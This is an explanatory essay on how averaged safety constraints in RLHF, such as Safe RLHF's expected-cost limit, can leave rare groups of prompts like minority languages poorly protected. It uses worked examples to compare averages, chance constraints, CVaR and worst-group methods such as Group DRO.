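# Whose Inputs an Averaged Safety Constraint Protects

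## What an averaged safety constraint is

An averaged safety constraint is a rule for training a language model that requires the average harmfulness of its responses over a set of prompts to stay below a limit. Researchers use such rules because they want a model to be as helpful as possible without becoming dangerous, and because the usual training methods can handle averages. But a model can meet the limit and still give harmful responses to a small part of the set, such as the prompts in one language, if its responses to the rest are safe enough. Who the constraint protects therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the set and the exact form of the rule.

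### Reward models and cost models

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and behave as people want, and one of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, developers teach the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and fit a separate model, the reward model, to those judgments. Third, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In early 2023, RLHF drew most of the attention in this later training, but it is now one part of a longer process.

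The usual reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It rests on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response i to response j is

σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. So a reward model can rank responses, but its scale has no natural zero, and no score marks the point at which a response stops being acceptable.

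A limit on harm needs a zero point, which a helpfulness score can do without because more is better. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) supplied one with what they called a cost model. They asked crowdworkers to label each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised plan is more helpful in the narrow sense than a refusal, and far more harmful.

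The cost model learns from the rankings to give the more harmful of two responses the higher number, and from the labels to put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. In the ICLR conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain the labels as comparisons with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

The labels don't determine how far below zero a safe response's cost should fall. The part of the training loss that comes from the labels keeps shrinking as the cost drops from −2 to −10 and beyond, and the rankings push the safer of two safe responses lower still. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores in their second and third rounds of training, which limits this drift but doesn't set a floor. An average of costs uses the size of every score, and the size is less reliable than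 the sign. Over the three rounds, the cost models put between 85% and 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero, but ranked only 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. People also find the ranking hard, as the crowdworkers' rate of agreement on safety was only about 67%.

### From every response to the average

With a reward R and a cost C in hand, Dai and colleagues wrote down what they wanted:

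maximise the expected value of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y.

Prompts come from a prompt distribution, which is the set of prompts used in training and their relative frequencies. If this formula had been kept, it would have protected everyone, at least for prompts in that distribution and to the extent that the cost model judged correctly.

They did not keep the requirement because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses, they wrote, "is not straightforward using RL methods". A model can produce an astronomical number of responses to one prompt, but training samples only a handful of them; the Safe RLHF runs sampled two per prompt. Reinforcement learning uses samples to estimate averages, and those samples provide little information about the worst response that was not drawn. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback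 via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) similarly explains that the field relaxed the requirement because enforcing it directly would mean searching an enormous space of responses with a cost function that nobody can write out as a formula.

So Dai and colleagues gave the constraint the same shape as the objective. In place of a condition on every response they put a condition on the mean:

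E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0.

Here d is a margin that the developer picks. The formula requires the mean cost to be at most −d, a limit written as t from here on. Dai and colleagues set t to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. They describe d as a control on the probability of harmful responses, but this overstates its effect, because d limits only the mean cost. A model that scores −10 on half its responses and +4 on the other half has a mean cost of exactly −3, so it meets the stricter limit even though half its responses are unsafe.

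The mean in this formula is taken over prompts and responses together. A model that gives a harmful response to each prompt one time in a hundred can therefore have the same mean cost as a model that always gives a harmful response to one prompt in a hundred. The first model exposes every user to a small risk, while the second puts all the risk on the people who send that one kind of prompt.

### How training enforces the average

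Training needs a way to trade helpfulness against the constraint, and Dai and colleagues used a standard device, the Lagrange multiplier. It is a weight λ on cost, never negative, which training adjusts as it goes. Writing J_R for expected reward and J_C for expected cost plus the margin, the problem becomes

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ·J_C.

In practice the two parts take turns. The language model takes a step that raises reward and lowers cost, with cost weighted by the current λ. Then λ itself moves, by the rule

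ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·J_C,

where α is a small step size and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for J_C. The first round began with λ = 1 and α = 0.01. At that point a moving average of +5 multiplies λ by about 1.05, and a moving average of −5 multiplies it by about 0.95. Small changes like these add up over many steps. Because the two terms are rescaled to keep the total steady, cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) in the update: one half when λ is 1, and one eleventh when λ has fallen to 0.1.

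The easing-off is deliberate, because a constraint that kept pressing after the model had met it would push the model toward refusing everything, which is safe but useless. Dai and colleagues compared their method with training runs that fixed the weight on cost at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. High values sacrificed helpfulness, low values sacrificed safety, and even moderate values did worse than the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B (a small open model), to 2.45%. That is a large gain, which critics of averaged constraints have to acknowledge. But the 2.45% is itself an average over a set of test prompts, and it would be the same whether the remaining failures were spread across the set or concentrated in one part of it.

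A single λ applies to all prompts. An unsafe response to a rare kind of prompt still gets a high cost, and training discourages it, but that cost is weighted by the same λ/(1 + λ) as the cost on every other prompt. The weight falls once the overall average cost is comfortably under the limit, even if a small group of users is still receiving unsafe responses.

The method also doesn't keep the average under the limit throughout training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can break the constraint for a while as λ adapts, and that people may inspect or even deploy models from the middle of training. They propose a method that, with high probability, keeps every model run during training within the limits, including the slightly altered copies used for exploration. This is a much stronger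 guarantee over the course of training, but it adds no protection for particular users, because each limit is still an expectation over the whole prompt distribution. Their framework allows several limits at once, but their examples, which are toxicity, deception and privacy violations, separate kinds of harm rather than groups of users.

Three years after Safe RLHF, its constraint remains a common starting point for research. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the "standard constrained RLHF objective". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty but keeps the expectation, arguing that constraining each response would amount to worst-case optimization, which is brittle. The argument has some merit. If a cost model misjudges even 5% of responses, the response with the worst score will often be one it misjudged,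 and training will adjust to that error.

But this argument is against only one extreme, and many constraints are possible between limiting the worst single response and limiting the mean over all responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), for example, constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference model. The original difficulty may also have been less fundamental than it looked in 2023. Kim, Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research showed that, under mild assumptions, the original safety objective has an exact solution, which a simpler training method called SafeDPO can target directly.

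### Safety compensation

A model can meet an averaged safety constraint when very safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others, a problem Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. In their two-prompt example, the model's response to the first prompt has a cost of −10, and its response to the second has a cost of +5. The mean is −2.5, which is below zero, so the model meets the constraint even though its second response is unsafe.

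Peng and colleagues call a model "expected safe" when its mean cost is at most zero, and "critically safe" when every response to every prompt in the data has a cost of at most zero. Every critically safe model is expected safe, but an expected safe model may not be critically safe, as the two-prompt model shows.

One response at −10 offsets two at +5, so with these scores up to two thirds of all prompts could get unsafe responses before the mean rose above zero. With the stricter limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, the two-prompt model fails because its mean is −2.5. But it passes again if the first response's cost falls from −10 to −11, which brings the mean to −3. The person who sent the second prompt still gets the same unsafe response, and the only change is that the cost model rates an already safe response as safer.

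In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe expected safety constraints as "widely adopted" and say that compensation in a trained model leaves some responses overly restrictive and others unsafe. Their remedy counts only positive costs, so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones.

Removing the credit solves only part of the problem. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Harmless responses then can't cancel out harmful ones, but they still lower the average because they count in the denominator. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) make this point about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. A model can stay within a limit on average safety loss while becoming much less safe on a small subset of prompts, because many easy examples dilute the failures. The damage falls on a particular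 group when those prompts all come from the same people, but not when they have nothing in common.

### A worked example with three languages

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts, of which 95% are in language A, 4% in language B and 1% in language C. A harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0, so the mean cost is the share of responses that are harmful. The developer requires this share to stay below 1%. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful response equally well in all three languages.

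| Language | Share of prompts (p) | Prompts | Harm rate | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 9,500 | 0.5% | 47.5 |
| B | 4% | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| C | 1% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 0.955% | 95.5 |

The limit allows 100 harmful responses in 10,000 and the model produces 95.5, so it passes. Language C accounts for 1% of the prompts but about 42% of the harmful responses. Its speakers face a harm rate 80 times that of language A.

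Compensation works here without any negative costs. Suppose the harm rate in language A fell from 0.5% to 0.4%, a change that few of its speakers would notice. That would remove 9.5 expected harmful responses from the total, so the rate in language C could rise from 40% to 49.5% and the overall average would still be 0.955%. If the rate in A instead rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, the total would reach 105 and the model would fail, even though the rate in C had stayed at 40%, far higher than in any other language.

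During training, the multiplier λ would adjust only to these totals. The average of 0.955% is under the limit, so λ would fall and the penalty on harmful responses would weaken, even though four in ten responses in language C are still harmful.

When the average passes, the developer can truthfully report that fewer than one response in a hundred is harmful, but users are not equally protected. If a user sends two prompts and the responses are independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful response is about 1% for a speaker of language A and 64% for a speaker of language C.

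## What averages, chance constraints and CVaR guarantee in theory

The model in the example passed a 1% limit even though 40% of its responses in language C were harmful. Simple algebra gives the highest harmful rate the model could have in that language and still pass, under this limit and under a chance constraint or a CVaR constraint.

### Limits on the average

In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) write a predictor's average loss as the average of its losses on separate subgroups, weighted by their size. Costs work the same way. If a group makes up a share p of the prompt distribution, then

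overall mean cost = p × (group's mean cost) + (1 − p) × (mean cost of all other prompts).

When costs can't be negative, the other prompts contribute zero or more, so the group's own contribution can't exceed the limit t. Dividing by p gives

group's mean cost ≤ t/p.

With a limit of 1% on the average harm rate, this formula guarantees that language A, with 95% of the prompts, has a harm rate of at most about 1.05%. The bound is 25% for language B, with 4% of the prompts, and 100% for language C, with 1%, so C has no guarantee. No proof can improve on these figures, because a model that caused harm on every prompt in C and on no others would have an average harm rate of exactly 1%, which is within the limit.

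The limit restricts how many people can be badly off at once. Prompts with a harm rate of 40% or more can make up at most 2.5% of the total, because 2.5% × 40% already reaches the limit. But the limit doesn't restrict who those people are, so to guarantee speakers of C a harm rate of at most 1%, the developer would have to lower the overall limit to 0.01%. That would allow one harmful response in the test of 10,000 prompts, compared with the roughly 95 that the model in the example produces.

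Negative costs make matters worse. If no response can cost less than some floor −b, the other prompts can pull the average down by as much as (1 − p)b, and the bound becomes

group's mean cost ≤ (t + (1 − p)b)/p.

Without a floor on scores, an averaged constraint doesn't limit how badly the group can score, because safe enough responses elsewhere can offset any score. Even a floor may not help much. Suppose scores run from −10 (safest) to +10 (least safe) and the limit is −3, the stricter of the two that Dai and colleagues used. A group with 35% of the prompts could then get the worst possible score on every response if everyone else always got the best one, since 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 10 = −3. With a limit of zero, half of all prompts could get the worst score.

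Cost models seem to have a floor in practice. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the cost model released with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B's responses to 1,000 prompts, and its scores appeared to be bounded. But this observation covers only one trained model, and nobody chose the floor with any group in mind.

In all these formulas, p is the group's share of the prompts that the developer averages over, which may differ from its share of users. If 5% of users speak a language but 0.5% of the prompts are in it, p is 0.5%. A language missing from the prompts has no guarantee under any limit.

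### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits how often costs are high. It has the form

P(C ≥ c) ≤ δ,

where c is a cost threshold and δ is the tolerance, the share of cases that may reach the threshold. In finance the same idea goes by the name of value-at-risk (VaR), which is the cost that only a set share of cases exceeds. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed training algorithms for chance constraints and for CVaR. Dai and colleagues cite Chow's work for their original requirement that every response be safe, but both of these constraints are weaker than that, because they allow some bad cases.

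When costs can be negative, a chance constraint has a clear advantage over an average because it doesn't let extremely safe responses offset unsafe ones. A response with a cost of −10 counts the same as one with a cost of −0.1, since both are under the threshold. The guarantee for a group still depends on the group's share of the prompts, p. Cases at or over the threshold make up at most δ of the total, so they make up at most δ/p of the group's cases. If δ is 5%, at least half the responses to a group with 10% of the prompts must be under the threshold, and a group with 5% or less has no guarantee.

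A chance constraint also doesn't limit how bad the tolerated cases are. If the tolerance is 5%, a model passes whether its worst 5% of responses exceed the threshold by 1 or by 100. An optimizer can even benefit from making these responses worse if that brings others under the threshold.

In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, adding a chance constraint raised the average cost of the worst runs. A buyer watches a price that doubles with probability 65% or halves with probability 35% at each of up to 20 steps, and must decide when to accept it. With no constraint on risk, one learning algorithm found a strategy whose 95th-percentile cost was 3.22 and whose worst 5% of runs cost 3.33 on average. Chow and colleagues then added a chance constraint that costs of 3 or more occur in at most 5% of runs. The 95th percentile fell to 2.30, well below the limit of 3, but the average of the worst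 5% rose to 4.01. When they constrained that average directly, it fell to 2.21.

The result depends on the algorithm as well as the constraint. With a different algorithm that learned from whole runs, the chance constraint reduced the average of the worst 5% from 4.46 to 2.06. So a chance constraint allows a bad tail but doesn't always produce one. The problems tested are also small and have a known cost for every outcome, which is far from the conditions of language model training.

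### CVaR

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost over the worst share α of cases. (From here on α is this tail share, and no longer the step size in the update of λ.) Rockafellar and Uryasev gave it the form that most later work uses:

CVaR_α(C) = min over v of { v + (1/α)·E[(C − v)₊] },

where (C − v)₊ is the amount by which a cost exceeds the threshold v, or zero if it doesn't.

This gives the mean of the worst cases because of where the minimum falls. Raising v a little increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(C > v)/α. The two changes cancel when exactly a share α of cases lies above v, so the minimum falls there. At that point the second term is the average excess of the worst cases over v, and adding v gives their average cost.

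Suppose seven of ten responses have a cost of 0 and the others have costs of 2, 4 and 9. At a tail share of 20%, CVaR is the mean of the two highest costs, 6.5, and the formula with v = 4 gives 4 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5. At 25%, the tail contains two and a half responses, so the response with a cost of 2 gets half weight and CVaR is 5.6. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the formula does not require costs to vary continuously. This matters for test sets, where costs take discrete values. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) treated such cases in detail in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

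With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible cost. CVaR is never lower than the value-at-risk (VaR) for the same tail share, so portfolios with low CVaR must also have low VaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. A CVaR limit of t at α = 5% therefore implies the chance constraint that at most 5% of cases cost more than t, and it also limits how bad those cases are.

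It also gives a guarantee to groups. Take any group with share p, and any threshold v. The group's mean cost is at most v plus its mean excess over v. The group's excess is only part of the total excess, so its mean excess is at most E[(C − v)₊]/p. If p is at least α, dividing by α instead of p can only make this number larger or leave it the same, so

group's mean cost ≤ v + (1/α)·E[(C − v)₊].

This is true for every v, and the minimum of the right-hand side over v is CVaR. So a CVaR limit of t guarantees that every group with a share of at least α has a mean cost of at most t. The proof doesn't assume that costs are positive, so safe responses to other people can't weaken this guarantee.

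For a group smaller than α, add other prompts to it until the combined set has a share of exactly α. By the result just proved, the mean cost of the combined set is at most t. If costs can't be negative, the added prompts contribute at least zero, so the group's own contribution, p/α times its mean, can't exceed t either. Hence

group's mean cost ≤ tα/p.

If costs can be negative, safety compensation is again possible within the tail for these small groups. With a floor of −10, a limit of zero and α = 5%, the bound for a 1% group is 40. This is much tighter than the bound of 990 from an average constraint, but it is still above any likely score.

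The table below gives the highest harm rate a group of each size could have under each kind of limit. A prompt's harm rate is the probability that the model's response to it is harmful.

| Constraint | 50% of prompts | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate at most 1% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| At most 1% of prompts with a harm rate above 1% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 20.8% | 100% |
| CVaR of prompts' harm rates at most 1%, with α = 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

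A strict enough limit on the average could match the guarantees in the CVaR row. If the overall harm rate had to be below 0.05%, the t/p bound would guarantee a harm rate of at most 1% for every group with 5% of the prompts, and at most 5% for a group with 1%. But that limit would reject a model with a harm rate of 0.5% for everybody, while the CVaR constraint would accept it. CVaR therefore gives groups a guarantee without requiring the developer to drive harm almost to zero everywhere.

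Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, rely on a result stronger than the bound above. The CVaR of conditional mean costs exactly equals the highest mean cost of any subpopulation with a share of at least α, which also makes CVaR a form of distributionally robust optimization. The developer doesn't need to name the subpopulations in advance, which Li and colleagues argue is often hard. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they found that a prediction model's errors varied significantly between groups defined by age and race together. They suggest choosing α based on the size of the smallest group one wants to protect, which gave 5% in that data.

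In the three-language example, suppose that every prompt has the harm rate of its language. The worst 5% of prompts are then all those in languages B and C, and

CVaR at α = 5% = (1% × 40% + 4% × 2%)/5% = 9.6%.

A limit of 1% would reject this model by a wide margin, but it would not force language C's harm rate down to 1%. If language B's rate fell to 0.5%, the same as language A's, the model could pass with a rate of 3% in C, because C makes up only a fifth of the tail. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% in C, the developer would have to set α to 1%.

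Li and colleagues also start from an acceptable loss and look for the smallest share α* at which the worst subpopulation still meets it. For the three-language model and a loss limit of 1%, α* is 91%. The model therefore meets the limit for any group that makes up at least 91% of the prompts, but for any smaller share, some set of prompts of that size exceeds it.

When the tail share α is small, the CVaR estimate depends on few prompts. With α = 1% and 10,000 test prompts, it uses only the worst 100. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that estimates are most prone to error in this part of the distribution. The objection to worst-case constraints, that the worst scores are often the cost model's mistakes, also applies to a tail this small.

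### Responses, prompts and the meaning of "worst"

The guarantee of 9.6% came from ranking prompts by their harm rates. If developers instead have one response per prompt and a yes-or-no verdict on each, applying the same formulas to the pooled responses gives a guarantee no stronger than an average constraint does. When every cost is 0 or 1, the probability that a cost reaches 1 equals the mean cost, so a chance constraint with a tolerance of 1% is equivalent to the 1% average constraint.

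CVaR only changes the scale. Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, give an equivalent definition in which one reweights the cases to make the outcome as bad as possible, but may not multiply any case's probability by more than 1/α. If a share h of responses is harmful, reweighting can raise this to h/α, or to 1 if h/α is larger than that. So

CVaR_α = min(h/α, 1).

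For the three-language model this is 0.955%/5% = 19.1%. Any limit on it is equivalent to a limit on the average, so capping it at 20% is the same as capping the average at 1%. It would also be 19.1% if every prompt in every language had a harm rate of 0.955%.

Löhr and colleagues distinguish this pooled version of CVaR from two others. The first takes the CVaR of the possible responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. The second takes each prompt's mean cost and then the CVaR over prompts, as in the 9.6% figure. They reject the first because good results for one patient could offset a bad tail for another. They choose the pooled version because large errors should be rare "irrespective of their origin". That choice matters with graded costs, since the pooled tail picks out the most severe responses, but with yes-or-no costs the pooled CVaR depends only on the overall rate.

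*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the averaged version to language models to reduce safety compensation. Its method follows earlier risk-averse RLHF. It optimizes the worst share of responses to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. This reduces offsetting between responses to the same prompt, but not between prompts.

The three-language example shows how much the order of these steps matters. The table gives each measure at α = 5% for the original model, one that spreads the same amount of harm evenly over all prompts, and one that harms speakers of C every time.

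| Measure | Original model (C at 40%) | Same total harm, spread evenly | C at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 0.955% | 0.955% | 1.555% |
| CVaR over all responses pooled | 19.1% | 19.1% | 31.1% |
| CVaR within each prompt, then averaged | 12.1% | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| CVaR over prompts' harm rates | 9.6% | 0.955% | 21.6% |

CVaR computed within each prompt scores the model that concentrates harm on language C better than the one that spreads it evenly. It also doesn't change when the harm rate in C rises from 40% to 100%. This is because once a prompt's harm rate reaches 5%, the worst 5% of its responses are all harmful, so the measure can't get any worse. Graded harm scores would reduce this effect but wouldn't remove the averaging over prompts, which causes part of it.

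Only CVaR over prompts' harm rates correctly ranks the concentrated model as worse than the even one. It is also the hardest to compute, because nobody observes a prompt's harm rate directly. Li and colleagues treat this as the main technical problem and estimate the rates with a second model trained to predict them from chosen attributes. With a language model, a developer can also sample many responses to each prompt, but too few samples will exaggerate the tail. If every prompt had a true harm rate of 0.5% and the developer drew one response to each, the observed rates would all be 0 or 1, and CVaR at α = 5% would come out at about 10% instead of 0.5%.

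### The same costs borne by different people

All the measures so far, except the one that takes CVaR within each prompt, are law-invariant. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) defines a law-invariant measure as one that gives two random costs the same value if they have the same distribution. The mean, VaR and CVaR all have this property. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* places the mean and CVaR in a wider family of law-invariant measures, which differ in how they weight levels of cost. Its stochastic dominance constraint, which compares two whole cost distributions, also uses no information about who bears the costs.

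Suppose the 100 prompts in language C swap harm rates with 100 scattered prompts in language A, so that the prompts in C now have a rate of 0.5% and the 100 in A have a rate of 40%. The average is still 0.955% and CVaR over prompts is still 9.6%, but the two models are very different for the people who use them. Before the swap, speakers of C face a 40% risk every time they write. After the swap, a speaker of A who sends typical prompts faces a 40% risk on about one in a hundred of them, and an average risk of about 0.9%.

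A developer can recover this difference by changing what counts as a case. Suppose each case is a user, whose harm rate is averaged over typical prompts in their language, and each language has the same share of users as of prompts. CVaR at α = 5% is then 9.6% for the original model and about 1.8% after the trade. This calculation requires records that link prompts to users or at least to languages.

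Law-invariance also makes CVaR appealing. Because CVaR ignores labels, it protects every group larger than the tail share α, including groups nobody thought to name. For the same reason, it can't require that a particular small group, such as speakers of language C, be safe. A developer who wants that must either lower α for everybody or write the group into the constraint.

### Does training push harm toward rare groups?

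The argument so far has been about what constraints permit. A stronger claim is that training under an averaged constraint moves harm to rare groups. A harmful response to a rare prompt adds little to the average, so training a model to be as helpful as possible would seem to push it to use up its allowed harm on rare prompts.

But a rare prompt also adds little to average helpfulness. If language C has 1% of the prompts, both the benefit and the cost of a risky response in C have a weight of 1%, and their ratio is the same as in any other language. Huang and colleagues' exact solution of the constrained problem makes this precise. Their version of the problem includes a common extra term, a penalty with weight β on the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution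 has moved from another. Assuming that some model can meet the constraint with room to spare, and writing cost C for the negative of their safety score, the best model gives response y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − λ·C(x, y))/β] / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The frequency of the prompt appears nowhere in this formula. The same λ applies to every prompt, and two prompts with the same rewards, costs and reference probabilities get the same responses, even if one is a thousand times as common as the other.

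Frequency affects the value of λ. In an invented example, every prompt has one harmful and one harmless response, with the same rewards and costs for all prompts. The reference model gives the harmful response 10% of the time for an easy group of prompts and 50% of the time for a hard group. Training then multiplies the odds of harm in both groups by the same factor, and λ settles at the value that makes the overall harm rate 1%.

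| Share of the hard group | Harm rate, hard group | Harm rate, easy group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8% | 0.93% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.11% |

In both rows, the odds of harm in the hard group are nine times those in the easy group, as they were before training. The easy group has the lowest harm rate in the table when it is rare, so rarity alone doesn't raise a group's harm rate here. But the hard group has a much higher harm rate when it is rare, because it then has almost no effect on λ.

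A separate multiplier for each prompt would address this, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* calls tuning the multiplier to individual prompts "tedious". A CVaR constraint changes the weights automatically. In the Lagrangian that Chow and colleagues use, costs above the threshold v get a weight of λ/α, and costs below it get none. In the three-language example, with prompts' harm rates as the costs and α = 5%, the excess harm in languages B and C would get a weight of 20λ, and harm in language A would get none.

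The exact solution also makes assumptions that don't hold in real training, and each failure can make a language's rarity matter again. It assumes the model can choose its responses to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that helps in one language can hurt in another, and the average weights each effect by how common the language is. An update that lowers the harm rate in language A by 0.1 percentage points and raises it in C by 5 points reduces the overall average, because 95% × 0.1 is more than 1% × 5. Training on the average cost would accept that update. The less spare capacity a model has, the more often it should face such trade-offs.

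Training also has far less information about which responses are harmful in language C than in language A. With two sampled responses per prompt, as in the Safe RLHF runs, the example's prompts would yield 19,000 responses in A and 200 in C. The small sample makes testing C unreliable too. If the true harm rate in C were 1%, a test with one response to each of C's 100 prompts would find no harmful response about 37% of the time. High-confidence methods can account for this uncertainty in the overall average, but they provide no guarantee for C unless they treat it separately.

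Errors in the cost model may matter most, since every constraint in this section takes its scores as given, but their effect depends on the kind of error. Comparisons between responses determine only differences in score. They leave a constant undetermined, which Huang and colleagues note can vary from prompt to prompt. If a cost model scored every response in language C five points too low, the shift would cancel out of the formula for π, and training would still prefer the safer responses in C. But the shift would lower the measured average and therefore λ, and it could move C out of the worst 5% of scores, where a CVaR constraint would no longer protect it. Huang and colleagues avoid the effect on λ by requiring an improvement over the reference model instead of setting a fixed limit, since the shift then appears on both sides and cancels.

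This cancellation does not occur when the cost model confuses harmful and harmless responses. If the cost model had few training examples in language C and gives some harmful responses in that language a score of −5, a higher λ makes the language model more likely to give those responses. A test that uses the same cost model will count them as safe.

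## What worst-group and distributionally robust constraints guarantee in theory

A developer who wants to protect language C can either name it in the constraint or leave the groups unnamed and require safety under many different mixes of prompts.

### A limit for each named group

A worst-group constraint requires the mean cost to stay below the limit in every named group separately:

E[C | group g] ≤ t for every group g on the list.

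With a limit of 1%, the three-language model passes in language A, where its harm rate is 0.5%, and fails in B (2%) and C (40%). Safe responses in A can't offset unsafe ones in C. The bound for each group is t regardless of the group's share p, so speakers of C get the same guarantee as speakers of A, who send 95 times as many prompts.

The guarantee also holds when the mix of languages changes. If every group's mean is at most t, so is the mean of any mixture of the groups. Suppose language C grew from 1% to 10% of prompts and A's share fell by the same amount. The original model's average harm rate would rise from 0.955% to 4.5%, while a model that met the 1% limit in each language would still average at most 1%. The guarantee assumes that speakers of each language keep sending the same kinds of prompts.

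Within each group, though, the constraint is an average, so the t/p bound applies to its subgroups. If C's overall harm rate is 1%, a dialect that makes up 5% of C's prompts could still have a harm rate of 20%.

### How Group DRO finds the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a training algorithm for this kind of goal, called Group DRO (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization). They wrote it for classifiers, whose errors they measure with a loss. Cost can take the place of loss here. The aim is to make the highest group loss as low as possible:

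min over the model, max over weights q, of Σ q_g · E[loss | group g].

The weights q_g are never negative and add up to 1. For a fixed model, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the formula really does describe the worst group. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
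3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Adjust the model to reduce ℓ, with a step proportional to the new q_g.

If a group's losses stay high, its weight grows exponentially because each update multiplies it. Suppose the three languages start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and each round updates every language once with a loss equal to its harm rate. If the harm rates stayed fixed, C would have 42% of the weight after 10 rounds and 96% after 100. Even if the weights started at the languages' shares of prompts, C would overtake A after about 115 rounds. In a real run, the harm rate in C should fall as its weight rises, which slows the growth.

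An earlier algorithm switched at each step to the group with the worst average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that changing the weights gradually made training more stable. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the exponential update to training language models on human preferences. Their version divides each loss by the group's share of the data, so rare groups get larger updates when they appear.

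Group DRO has no limit t at which it stops. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, added one. They minimise the overall error while keeping each group's error below a threshold, and they give each group its own multiplier:

λ_g(new) = max(λ_g + η·(group's mean cost − t), 0).

For the three-language model with a limit of 1%, λ_C rises by 0.39η in the first round and λ_B by 0.01η, while λ_A stays at zero because A is under its limit. Safe RLHF's single λ would fall in the same situation because the overall average is within the limit.

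Separate multipliers also change the exact solution that Huang and colleagues derived for the average constraint. If the groups don't overlap, λ_g/p_g replaces λ in their formula for prompts in group g, because a group's mean cost is its total contribution divided by p_g. A multiplier of a given size therefore weights the cost of each prompt in C 95 times as heavily as the cost of each prompt in A.

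### Labels, data and the choice of groups

Both algorithms need a group label for each training example, although the finished model doesn't need one for its users. Software can usually recognise a language, but age, disability and ethnicity are harder to infer, and collecting them may be illegal. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give the example of American lenders, who may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

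Each group also needs enough data. One of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets contains 4,795 training photographs of birds, usually on a matching background, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. A large neural network can fit all of these photographs perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so a rule about the largest loss has almost no further effect on training. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Group DRO with standard settings classified 41.1% of the worst group's test examples correctly, the same as ordinary training on the average loss.

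The results changed when Sagawa and colleagues used strong regularization, a penalty that keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy with Group DRO was then 84.6% on the birds and 86.7% on the faces, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 0.9 points higher with Group DRO on the birds and 2.3 points lower on the faces.

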